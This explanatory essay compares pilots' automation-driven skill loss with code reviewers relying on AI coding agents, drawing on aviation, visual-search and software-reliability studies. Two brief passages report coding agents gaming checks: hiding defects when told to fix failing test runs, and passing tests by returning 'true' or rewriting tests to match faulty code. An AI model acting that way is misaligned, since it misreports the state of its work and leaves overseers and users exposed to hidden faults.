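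Pilots may not realise how far their skills have slipped. In a study reported in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots rated their instrument flying highly, then flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. This study also had no earlier scores for comparison, so it shows overconfidence more clearly than decline.

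Not every comparison has found a problem. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes found no significant difference between traditional and advanced cockpits in voluntary reports of unstable approaches that pilots had flown by hand. But these reports contain only what pilots notice and choose to mention, so they are a weak test of skill.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

*Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (Lowy, 2011) reported that safety and industry officials feared pilots who had lost their hands-on instincts would cause more fatal accidents. Haslbeck and colleagues later named two crashes as prominent signs of poor manual flying. The official investigations of both crashes support a more complicated account.

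Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot pulled the nose up too far, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, pointed in its 2012 final report to the copilots' lack of training in flying by hand and handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. It also criticised how the cockpit presented the problem. The BEA did not conclude that years of automated flight had eroded the crew's skills, and they may never have learned the skills they needed.

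Asiana flight 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three of the 307 people on board. The pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic airspeed control, and the crew noticed too late that the aircraft was slowing down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2014 that the crew had mismanaged the descent and monitored their speed poorly. It thought that reliance on automation, fatigue, workload and the crew's expectations had probably all contributed to the poor monitoring. It also criticised the complexity of the automatic systems and how Boeing and Asiana had explained them, and recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often.

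### Automation has also made flying safer

This doesn't mean that airliners would be safer without automation. Early pilots avoided cloud and darkness because their senses could mislead them about which way was up, as Mosier explains. Instruments and automatic systems let crews fly safely in conditions that would once have kept them on the ground. Modern cockpits also warn of nearby aircraft and failing equipment. Airbus's accident statistics show a lower rate of fatal accidents for each new generation of jet, though not all of that improvement is due to automation, because engines, training and air traffic control improved too.

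Automation can also free people to do their other tasks better. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks at a time for ten minutes. People steered more accurately when the computer managed the fuel or monitored the gauges, although the benefits shrank with practice. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people took a task back. Ten minutes is far too short to reveal the skill loss that worries airlines, but the result suggests that people can alternate between automation and manual work without immediately performing worse.

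### What regulators asked airlines to do

Regulators have therefore tried to preserve manual skills without giving up automation. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that its analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The agency encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, such as when the crew was not busy.

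That November, the FAA issued binding rules requiring airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls, to fly by hand when their airspeed readings were unreliable, and to monitor the flight more effectively. Airlines had about five years to comply. The rules addressed both skill and attention, and they covered the situation that the crew of Air France 447 had failed to handle.

In a January 2016 audit, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The agency also had not made sure that airlines taught monitoring adequately. Without a record of how much pilots practiced, the FAA could hardly tell whether its advice had worked.

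The FAA repeated the advice in 2017, urging airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights. In November 2022, it issued broader guidance that treats manual flying, monitoring and the use of automated systems as parts of one job, which it calls flightpath management. This guidance is also advisory, so how often a pilot flies by hand on an ordinary flight still depends largely on the airline's policy and the pilot's choice.

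## How far does the comparison with pilots hold?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls aviation the best-established template for what automation does to human skill. For software, it finds only industry usage data and self-reports. Pilots' and engineers' jobs differ in several ways that affect which findings from the pilot studies apply to engineers.

| | Airline pilot | Code reviewer |
|---|---|---|
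| What they check | A live process | A finished change |
| Time to respond | Sometimes seconds | Usually hours or days |
| Can they undo errors? | Sometimes, if they act in time | Often, but not lost or leaked data |
| When mistakes become visible | Usually during the flight | Anywhere from minutes to years later |
| How stable the automation is | Much the same for years | New models every few months |
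| Required practice and tests | Recent landings, regular simulator checks | Usually none |

### Where reviewers have it easier

A pilot who misses a brief warning may not get a second chance to see it, but a pull request stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals, and medical screening, in which experts study an image for as long as they choose. Many of the aviation experiments on complacency resemble the vigilance work, so they may overstate the danger for a reviewer, who can reread the code, run the program, question the author or wait a day before deciding.

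Teams can usually undo a bad release by restoring the previous version. At the online shop, an engineer who realised that the index build was blocking orders could cancel it, and customers could order again. But the shop might never recover the sales it lost in the meantime, and a rollback can't undo a leak of customer data.

Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can roll back the change that caused it. A pilot on the wrong heading will probably find out within minutes, from the instruments or air traffic control. Software faults can stay hidden much longer. The blog tianpan.co (2026) reports an analysis of about 304,000 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes). Of the issues AI had introduced, 24.2% were still in the latest version of the code, as were 41.1% of the security issues. Many of these may be trivial, and the figures don't show how long each had been there.

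Reviewers may never need to take over from the AI. If an autopilot disconnects, a pilot has to fly the aircraft by hand, but a team whose coding agent goes offline can often release its next feature a day late. Being able to write code quickly without AI may therefore matter much less to a reviewer than manual flying does to a pilot.

Reviewers need judgment for every change, not only in emergencies, so they get far more practice at it than pilots get at diagnosing broken instruments. For the same reason, if their judgment did fade, they would start to miss faults in everyday reviews, even when the AI was working normally.

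### Where pilots have it easier

Pilots train on the type of aircraft they fly, and its automation behaves much the same from one year to the next. A reviewer may spend months learning where a coding agent tends to go wrong, and then a new model goes wrong in different places. People in Parasuraman's experiments caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, so new models might keep reviewers alert. But the automation in those experiments changed within minutes and failed often even at its best. A new model that makes fewer obvious mistakes but just as many subtle ones could easily make reviewers less alert.

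*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes American rules that require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to keep practising. To fly, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year.

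Most software engineers have no comparable requirement to stay in practice. They can go for months without debugging anything and still approve pull requests, and few employers would know.

Required practice hasn't solved the problem for pilots, though. The airline pilots in Casner's study flew regularly, yet made many of their worst errors when navigating by radio beacon, which none of them practised. The rule on landings makes pilots practise landing, but it does little for skills that a pilot can go years without using.

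### Would design judgment fade first?

In the United States, the rules on how recently a pilot must have flown are stricter for flying that involves more thinking. Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot with no passengers can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. They trace these limits to early research on forgetting, including the 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which suggested that thinking skills need more frequent practice than hand-eye skills, however well a person first learned them. The airline pilots were likewise better at steering than at keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

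This raises the question of whether engineers who rely on AI lose their design reasoning before they lose the ability to write code. An engineer who has written thousands of loops and database queries may be able to keep writing them for years without much practice. Design reasoning is more like navigation, because she has to keep in mind how the parts of a system affect one another and foresee what a change will do under conditions that nobody mentioned. The senior engineer at the shop might still be able to type the safe index command from memory, and so pass a coding test, but no longer think to ask how big the table is.

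The idea that coding skill fades more slowly than design skill is an inference from small studies of pilots, and nobody has tested it in software. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that coding, apart from the typing, is reasoning rather than a hand-eye skill, so it might fade just as fast as design.

Which tasks people hand over also matters. The airline pilots had let a computer navigate. Many engineers still design the software themselves and have an agent write it. For them, the pilot results might predict the reverse, with coding skills getting rusty while design skills stay sharp through use. Engineers who also let the agent plan the work would have the most to worry about.

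Defenders of delegation expect engineers to use the time they save to work on design. Casner and colleagues point out that one stated purpose of cockpit automation was, similarly, to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight. But pilots in the simulator spent some of that time on unrelated thoughts, and free time protects a skill only if people use it to practise that skill.

A before-and-after test of review skill could also check this idea by asking engineers to write a small program by hand and predict what several proposed changes would break. If engineers lose skills the way the pilots did, their predictions should worsen more than their programming.

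### What happens as AI-written code improves?

As AI makes fewer serious mistakes, reviewers will spend more of their time reading code that has nothing wrong with it. Research on visual search suggests that they may then miss a larger share of the faults that remain.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists many later experiments that found it, in tasks ranging from spotting road hazards to reading mammograms.

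One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects doesn't seem to change. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) add mind wandering, also seen in Casner's pilots, as a cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Either way, lapses in attention or reluctance to raise the alarm could affect a reviewer whose skill is fully intact.

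Experts also seem to miss more when targets are rare, even in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the clinic's mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the whole set in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference, but one would expect them to be more careful with patients who seemed real.

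People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the laboratory experiment and found that people missed 10% of targets when half the images had one and 31% when only 2% did. When people could correct their previous answer, those figures fell to 4% and 10%, and rarity no longer made a statistically significant difference. In many of the earlier misses, people had seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

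These results are encouraging for code reviewers, who can reread a change and withdraw an approval. But Fleck and Mitroff also thought radiologists would largely escape the effect because they work slowly, and the study by Evans and colleagues later suggested otherwise.

Reviewers still see faults often. Many of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed regularly met subtly incorrect code. But particular kinds of fault can still be rare. In a study described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who finds badly named functions every day could still overlook a database command that stops the shop from taking orders, if such a command appears only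 once a year.

Reading code also differs from searching an image, because a fault in code may have no distinctive appearance. The closest evidence from code review is about what reviewers expect to find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change that contained a security flaw. The researchers did not mention security at first, and 80 people missed the flaw. They then told those 80 that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and 20 found it.

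Those 20 evidently knew enough to recognise the flaw but had been looking for other things. The other 60 still missed it, many probably because they lacked the knowledge, though some said they had not paid enough attention. People who had reviewed code more often in the past year were more likely to find the flaw at the first attempt, while years of professional experience made no significant difference. This resembles the finding that pilots' recent practice mattered more than their total flying hours.

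Better AI can make software safer even if reviewers get worse at catching the remaining faults. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year, 10% of them contain a serious fault, and reviewers miss 30% of those faults. Then 300 faults get through. If AI improves until only 1% of changes contain a serious fault, but reviewers grow so used to good code that they miss 60%, only 60 faults get through, although the miss rate has doubled. Once there are fewer than 300 serious faults in the 10,000 changes, fewer get through than before even if reviewers catch none.

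This result holds only if the number of changes stays the same. If the company uses its better AI to make 100,000 changes a year, 1,000 of them (1%) will contain faults, and reviewers will miss 600 of those. The calculation also treats all faults as alike, but those that a very good AI still makes could be unusually hard to see or unusually harmful.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students did worse than one student alone.

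In code review, a single objection is usually enough to hold up a change, which is a better rule than majority voting. If two reviewers each miss 60% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 36% of faults will get past both. But two reviewers who have each spent a year reading good code from the same agent will probably miss many of the same faults.

### Is lost skill harmless if the AI is good enough?

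Many people would say that none of this will matter for long. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a paper on teaching physics students to work with AI, states the objection that AI will soon be so reliable that "checking is theater". The comparison with pilots offers some support for this view, since airlines have flown safely for years with crews who never practise navigating by beacon.

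Gan and Gan offer further support with a model of an organisation whose staff check work using an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Practice costs money and skill fades without it, so the organisation has to decide how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from skilled staff while the checker is working. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker pays for no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when the checker first fails. The organisation with the weakest checker keeps its staff in practice, and detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails.

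These numbers come from a calculation, not from a real company. If they are right and errors arrive evenly over time, the best checker catches more errors overall unless it is out of action more than about 19% of the time. That holds even if people regain no skill during a breakdown, and in the model they start regaining it at once. So it can be sensible to let people lose the skill.

Still, the objection is right only under certain conditions:

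- **Failures are rare, and their consequences are tolerable.** An average says little if one error during a breakdown could ruin the company.
- **People can tell when the AI has failed.** Gan and Gan's calculation assumes that everyone knows the checker is down. If a checker silently stops noticing one kind of fault, nobody will think to call in a human expert.
- **There is a safe way to manage without it.** The team can wait until the AI is working again, or use another check that doesn't share its weaknesses.
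- **Someone can establish that the AI is good enough without using the skill that people have lost.** Records of what went wrong after release could provide this evidence, but only for faults that come to light.

Retraining people once trouble starts is not enough by itself, because their existing skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. If training takes four months to have any effect and people lose 10% of their skill each month, Gan and Gan's formula implies that a team needs to start with 37% more skill than the minimum it needs.

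Changing the colour of a button on the shop's search page probably meets all of these conditions already. A command that rewrites every row of the orders table may not, because it could corrupt years of records without causing a visible error. By the time somebody noticed, the shop might have no clean backup left.

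## What happens to software reliability if review weakens?

When reviewers catch a smaller share of faults, more faults reach customers. How many more also depends on how much code a team ships and how often that code is faulty. A simple formula keeps these effects apart:

escaped defects = N × p × (1 − c × a × s)

N is the number of changes, and p is the share of them that contain a serious fault when they reach review. The letters c, a and s stand for coverage, attention and skill, so the part in brackets is the share of faults that reviewers miss.

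### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the online shop's engineers used to make 100 changes a month, ten of them faulty. People reviewed 90% of the changes, read 80% of those closely, and recognised 70% of the faults in the ones they read closely. They therefore caught about half of the faults and missed about five a month. The team then adopts coding agents and makes 300 changes a month, and 10% are still faulty.

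| Situation | Changes | Coverage | Attention | Skill | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| More changes, careful review | 300 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 14.9 |
| The same, with less skill | 300 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 19.2 |
| More changes, thinner review | 300 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 22.7 |
| The same, with less skill | 300 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24.8 |

Most of the increase in escaped defects comes from the larger number of changes. Tripling the changes triples the escaped defects, even if people review the extra code as carefully as before. Less thorough review then adds almost eight more defects, and a loss of skill adds only two on top of that.

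The same loss of skill does twice as much harm where review is still careful, because skill only matters for code that somebody reads closely. With careful review, the loss raises escaped defects from 14.9 to 19.2.

A team whose reviewers mostly skim could therefore lose a lot of skill without noticing much difference in its releases. It would find out only when it returned to careful review. If the shop did this after its engineers had lost skill, 19.2 defects a month would escape instead of the 14.9 its managers might expect.

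Better AI could offset the entire increase in escaped defects. In the table's worst case, the share of faulty changes would have to fall from 10% to about 2% to bring escaped defects back down to five.

The formula assumes that coverage, attention and skill are independent of one another and of where the faults are. Teams tend to skip review for changes they consider safe, which helps if they are right. Suppose only 2% of the 90 unreviewed changes are faulty, while the total number of faulty changes stays at 30. With thinner review and undiminished skill, about 20 defects would then escape instead of 22.7. But people also tend to skim long changes, which have more room for faults, and this would make the formula underestimate the number of escaped defects. The formula also counts every serious fault equally.

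### Is software becoming less stable?

In 2025, teams that used more AI tended to deliver more software, but often less reliably, according to DORA (2025), a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year. DORA has two main measures of stability (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code to users) that fail. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in the released software.

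*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is based on nearly 5,000 survey responses. Because the survey compares people who use AI to different degrees, it can't show that AI caused the instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains it found were "not a huge improvement" but were definitely an improvement.

DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. If so, an average across thousands of teams could hide large differences between them. DORA's May 2026 report on the financial returns from AI takes a similar view. According to DevOps Paradox's summary, *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), organisations without strong reviews and clear ways of working get more chaos when they adopt AI.

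Companies' own records suggest a much steeper decline. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes figures for 2026 that link AI use to 33.7% more completed tasks per developer, 54% more bugs per developer and 242.7% more incidents (events that disrupt a service) per pull request. That would mean almost three and a half times as many incidents for the same number of changes. Faros says the data come from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams.

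*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on programming with AI, treats such records as an important new kind of evidence because they don't depend on people's impressions. But Faros sells software for managing AI coding, so it benefits if customers worry about these problems. The percentage doesn't show how common incidents were before the rise. A rise from one incident per thousand changes to 3.4 would be much less alarming than a rise from 20 to 68. Some companies may also have started recording incidents more thoroughly.

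Independent evidence would be more convincing, but public outage records are poorly suited to the question. IncidentHub, a monitoring service, followed the status pages of 1,082 online service providers through the first half of 2026. It warns that these pages usually reflect outages that affect many customers and may leave out smaller ones. Providers also have little reason to mention there whether AI wrote the code that failed. So even if a count of public outages showed that services had become less reliable, it would not show whether AI or weaker review was responsible.

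Failure rates can also be misleading when the number of releases changes. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of software teams. When a less capable team adopted agents, its change failure rate improved, mostly because it divided the same work into more, smaller deployments. The number of failed deployments fell by only 5%, from 0.85 to 0.81 a week, which customers would barely have noticed.

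In a simulation of a highly capable team, AI-generated code shortened the time to deliver a change by 13%, but failed deployments doubled from 0.31 to 0.63 a week. The team's tests caught most defects, but using agents to help with testing and releases raised escaped defects per change from 0.026 to 0.036, because an agent told to repair a failing test run sometimes hid the defect instead of fixing it. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including how often agents hide defects, so they are more useful as warnings about what to measure than as forecasts.

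A team that makes many more changes will have more failures even if its failure rate stays constant. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its engineers used more AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing how it tests software, monitors it and rolls back bad releases.

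### Is AI-written code harder to maintain?

A change can work perfectly at release and still make the software less reliable later. If the code is hard to understand, the next person or agent to edit it is more likely to make a mistake. In the formula, such code raises p, the share of future changes that are faulty.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this kind of damage by comparing 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, Cursor increased the lines of code that projects added by a factor of three to five, but the gain disappeared after two months.

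Warnings from tools that scan code for likely problems rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard the logic is to follow, rose by 42%. These increases lasted longer than the early gain in speed. Projects with more warnings and more complex code later added new code more slowly, which may help explain why the gain in speed didn't last.

Much of the extra complexity came from having more code. After the researchers adjusted for each project's size and rate of change, Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, and complexity was only about 9% higher. The result is still a concern for reviewers, who have to understand the whole system no matter why it grew. But most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and had adopted Cursor by March 2025, when its agent was new. The study also didn't count failures that users experienced.

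*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of maintainability, in which people changed code that somebody else had written with or without AI. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a small web application, some with an AI assistant and others without. The researchers then randomly assigned each member of a second group one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

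People who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long to change it as people who inherited code written without AI. Their finished programs were also about as good, averaging 8.49 on a ten-point scale of code quality, compared with 8.44 for the others. In both groups, the median program's tests exercised 70% of the code. The researchers found no sign that AI-assisted code was consistently harder to maintain.

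This is good evidence that AI help does not automatically produce code that other people struggle with. But the study ran in late 2024, before most developers used agents, and was too small to detect modest differences. The original application had only about 2,500 lines, so a newcomer could read all of it in an afternoon.

The two studies can be reconciled. A single feature written with AI may be no harder to change than one written by hand, but a project that adds features several times faster can become harder to understand as a whole. Borg and colleagues suggest that future research study excessive code generation and developers who understand less because they leave more of the thinking to AI. Neither problem would have had time to develop in an experiment with one round of changes.

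### Why flat revert rates can miss slow or hidden faults

Researchers often judge the quality of merged code by how often engineers later revert it, and the results have mostly been reassuring. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the revert rate stayed flat or fell slightly. When He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs there, they found that within two weeks of merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

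But the number of reverts can rise even when the share of changes reverted holds steady or falls. By April 2026, AI use at that company had raised pull requests per developer to about 1.8 times their earlier level. Reverts per developer had risen less, to about 1.4 times, so the revert rate had improved.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests in public projects for 90 days. Engineers reverted 11.5% of the human-written changes, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex agent and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. The rates for Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the feared maintenance burden had not appeared within 90 days, though people may have given the agents safer and better-defined tasks.

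Kraishan identified reverts by searching for signs of them in the descriptions of later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most. This method misses cases where an engineer rewrote the faulty code without mentioning a revert, and it could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file. The percentages are therefore best read as rough comparisons.

Even a perfect count of reverts would leave out many serious faults. Engineers usually revert a change when it fails soon after release and nothing else depends on it yet. Suppose an agent's change makes the online shop charge the wrong tax on orders to one region, and an accountant notices at the end of the year. By then, other code will depend on the faulty change, so an engineer will probably write a fix instead of reverting it. The revert rate won't include the mistake, although it affected customers for months.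 If nobody notices the wrong tax, there won't be a fix to count either.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checks on the files in about 302,600 AI-written commits before and after each change, then checked whether the problems AI had introduced were still in the latest version of the code. They found that 22.7% were, similar to the share tianpan.co reported, probably from an earlier version of this analysis. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), so there was little sign that teams steadily fixed the older ones.

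Most of these problems were minor. About 89% concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and AI fixed slightly more problems of this kind than it introduced. It did worse on security, introducing about one and a half times as many problems as it fixed. Liu and colleagues did not measure how long problems in human-written code survive, so the figures don't show that AI's mistakes last unusually long.

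Some of Liu and colleagues' examples show how a fault can stay hidden. In December 2024, Devin added a request to an outside service without setting a time limit for the reply. The code works as long as the service answers, but if the service stops responding, the program may wait forever. The fault was still there when the researchers checked. In another project, a call to an undefined variable would crash the program whenever someone used the affected feature, and it took the maintainer 42 days to fix it.

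Missing documentation updates can also cause problems over time. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 63.2% of AI-generated pull requests changed code without updating its documentation. Over the next 30 to 90 days, files changed this way were 8.6% to 11.7% more likely to need a fix than files whose documentation had been updated. These are relative increases, so a 20% risk would become about 22%. The undocumented changes may also have been made less carefully in other ways, which would explain part of the gap.

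Counting bug fixes instead of reverts has its own problems. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 18 of 20 projects devoted a larger share of their commits to fixing bugs after they adopted Claude Code. The median increase was 9.9 percentage points. This could mean that the projects had more bugs, or that they were fixing old ones because agents made it easier.

The same study offers some evidence for the second explanation. When a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to that file was AI-written less often than AI's share of all commits would predict. So AI's changes did not seem to cause more than their share of bugs. But the most recent commit to a file is often not the one that caused the bug, especially if the fault took months to appear.

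Together, these studies make it unlikely that AI-written code in general failed far more often than human-written code soon after release. They provide much less evidence about rare faults that are slow to appear, which experienced reviewers are most needed to catch.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, customers of Amazon's shopping site could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage tracker (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). At the time, Amazon blamed the release of a software change. The outage was one of four severe incidents on the site within a week. Amazon and the Financial Times gave very different accounts of AI's role.

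The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon briefing described a "trend of incidents" over several months that had affected large parts of the company's systems, and listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, The Decoder interpreted this to mean that experienced developers would now build less and review more.

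The newspaper later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the document before the staff meeting to discuss it. Roytburg (2026) relays this in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, along with a separate report by CNBC. According to CNBC, a senior vice president wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most important parts of the shop.

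Amazon rejected much of this in a public statement. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also said that it had introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims.

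The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different things. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice but types the command by hand has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Amazon's statement also covers outages from about one week, while the briefing reportedly described a pattern going back months. But the two accounts of the approval rule can't both be right, unless Amazon considered the rule and then dropped it. Without the internal documents, outsiders can't tell why someone removed the reference to AI, which may have been embarrassing or wrong.

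The only incident that both sides link to AI looks more like automation bias than skill decay. It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone reviewed the engineer's action or whether a more experienced person would have recognised the mistake.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over Amazon's cloud computing business, after the Financial Times reported that the company's own AI coding tools were involved in two outages. Employees told the newspaper that in both cases engineers had made changes without the approval Amazon normally required from a second person, according to Futurism. Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption, which it attributed to an engineer's mistake in setting up access permissions, and said the claim of a second was "entirely false", GeekWire reported. If the employees were right, the problem was a missing review rather than a reviewer's lack of skill.

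Requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change would improve coverage, but it would also give them more to read. In the worked example with thinner review, people reviewed 70% of the shop's changes and read half of those closely, which is 35% of all changes. If the rule raised coverage to 100% but the extra work left reviewers reading only 35% of changes closely, just as many defects would escape as before.

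## Can AI reviewers and tests replace the experienced engineer?

The rule that the Financial Times attributed to Amazon would have required a senior engineer to review many AI-assisted changes. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, sees the same shortage of reviewers but recommends letting AI agents review most changes, without making those changes wait for a person. If that works, it matters much less whether engineers lose their ability to review code.

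### The case for ending human review

Teams review code to find defects, keep the code consistent, spread knowledge and stay aware of what is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all of these goals more cheaply than people can. An agent can read each changed file in full, along with its history and tests, while a person often looks only at the changed lines. It can also write a fix and rerun the tests, and it can do all this at any hour. An agent can explain a change on request, which he thinks is better than a colleague's hurried comment.

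Monperrus calls it a dead end to have agents write code and people approve it. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error, which is hard to spot by reading them on a screen. The reviewer approves the change because the code looks correct and the tests pass, so the team believes somebody has properly checked it when nobody has. The review queue also grows as fast as the agents' output, and reviewers in a hurry check even less. Monperrus cites earlier research in which developers at large organisations spent 10–15% of their working hours on review. He thinks reviewing routine changes is no longer worth the time.

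The case for AI reviewers is strongest when you compare them with how people actually review, rather than with a careful expert who has plenty of time. In the worked example of the online shop with thinner review, people caught about a quarter of all faults. An AI reviewer can read every change in full without tiring, so it would do as well if it recognised only a quarter of the faults it read.

Monperrus's evidence is weaker than his conclusion, though. His is a position paper with no new data. Much of his case rests on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems repair real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The best systems went from solving under 2% of them to over 80% in a few years. But those systems were given a reported problem to fix, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. To support his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code,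 he cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, published years before coding agents existed. More recent review records, from GitHub and from the company that He and colleagues studied, are mixed.

His proposal is less sweeping than his title, *The End of Code Review*. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. A person would also step in when a reviewing agent reports that it is unsure, or when a change's correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. That last exception could be very large. The shop's index build, for example, was dangerous because of the size of one table, which nobody had mentioned in the request or the code.

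### Two teams that stopped requiring human review

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. In July 2025 its chief technology officer and two colleagues set up a team to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. The team's two rules are that humans must not write code or review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

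The team found that ordinary tests were not enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match faulty code. So the team wrote *scenarios*, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI model judged what share of the runs would satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

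McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the software is. The StrongDM team also still relies on human judgment, which it reserves for specifying what it wants and correcting the system as a whole. This way of working is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room to improve.

A team at OpenAI made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, used the company's Codex agent to build an internal product of about a million lines of code, none written by hand. They started in August 2025 and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the change until all the agents approve it.

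The engineers put most of their effort into making this possible. They let Codex start the application, click through it, and read its logs and performance measurements. They recorded design decisions beside the code, because an agent can't use knowledge that exists only in a chat or somebody's head. Codex also wrote automated checks that restrict which parts of the program may depend on which others.

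The same approach could have helped at the online shop. An AI reviewer could probably point out that an ordinary index build blocks writes. If it could also look up the size of the orders table, it would have a good chance of catching the fault. The senior engineer had an advantage partly because she knew a fact nobody had given the agent.

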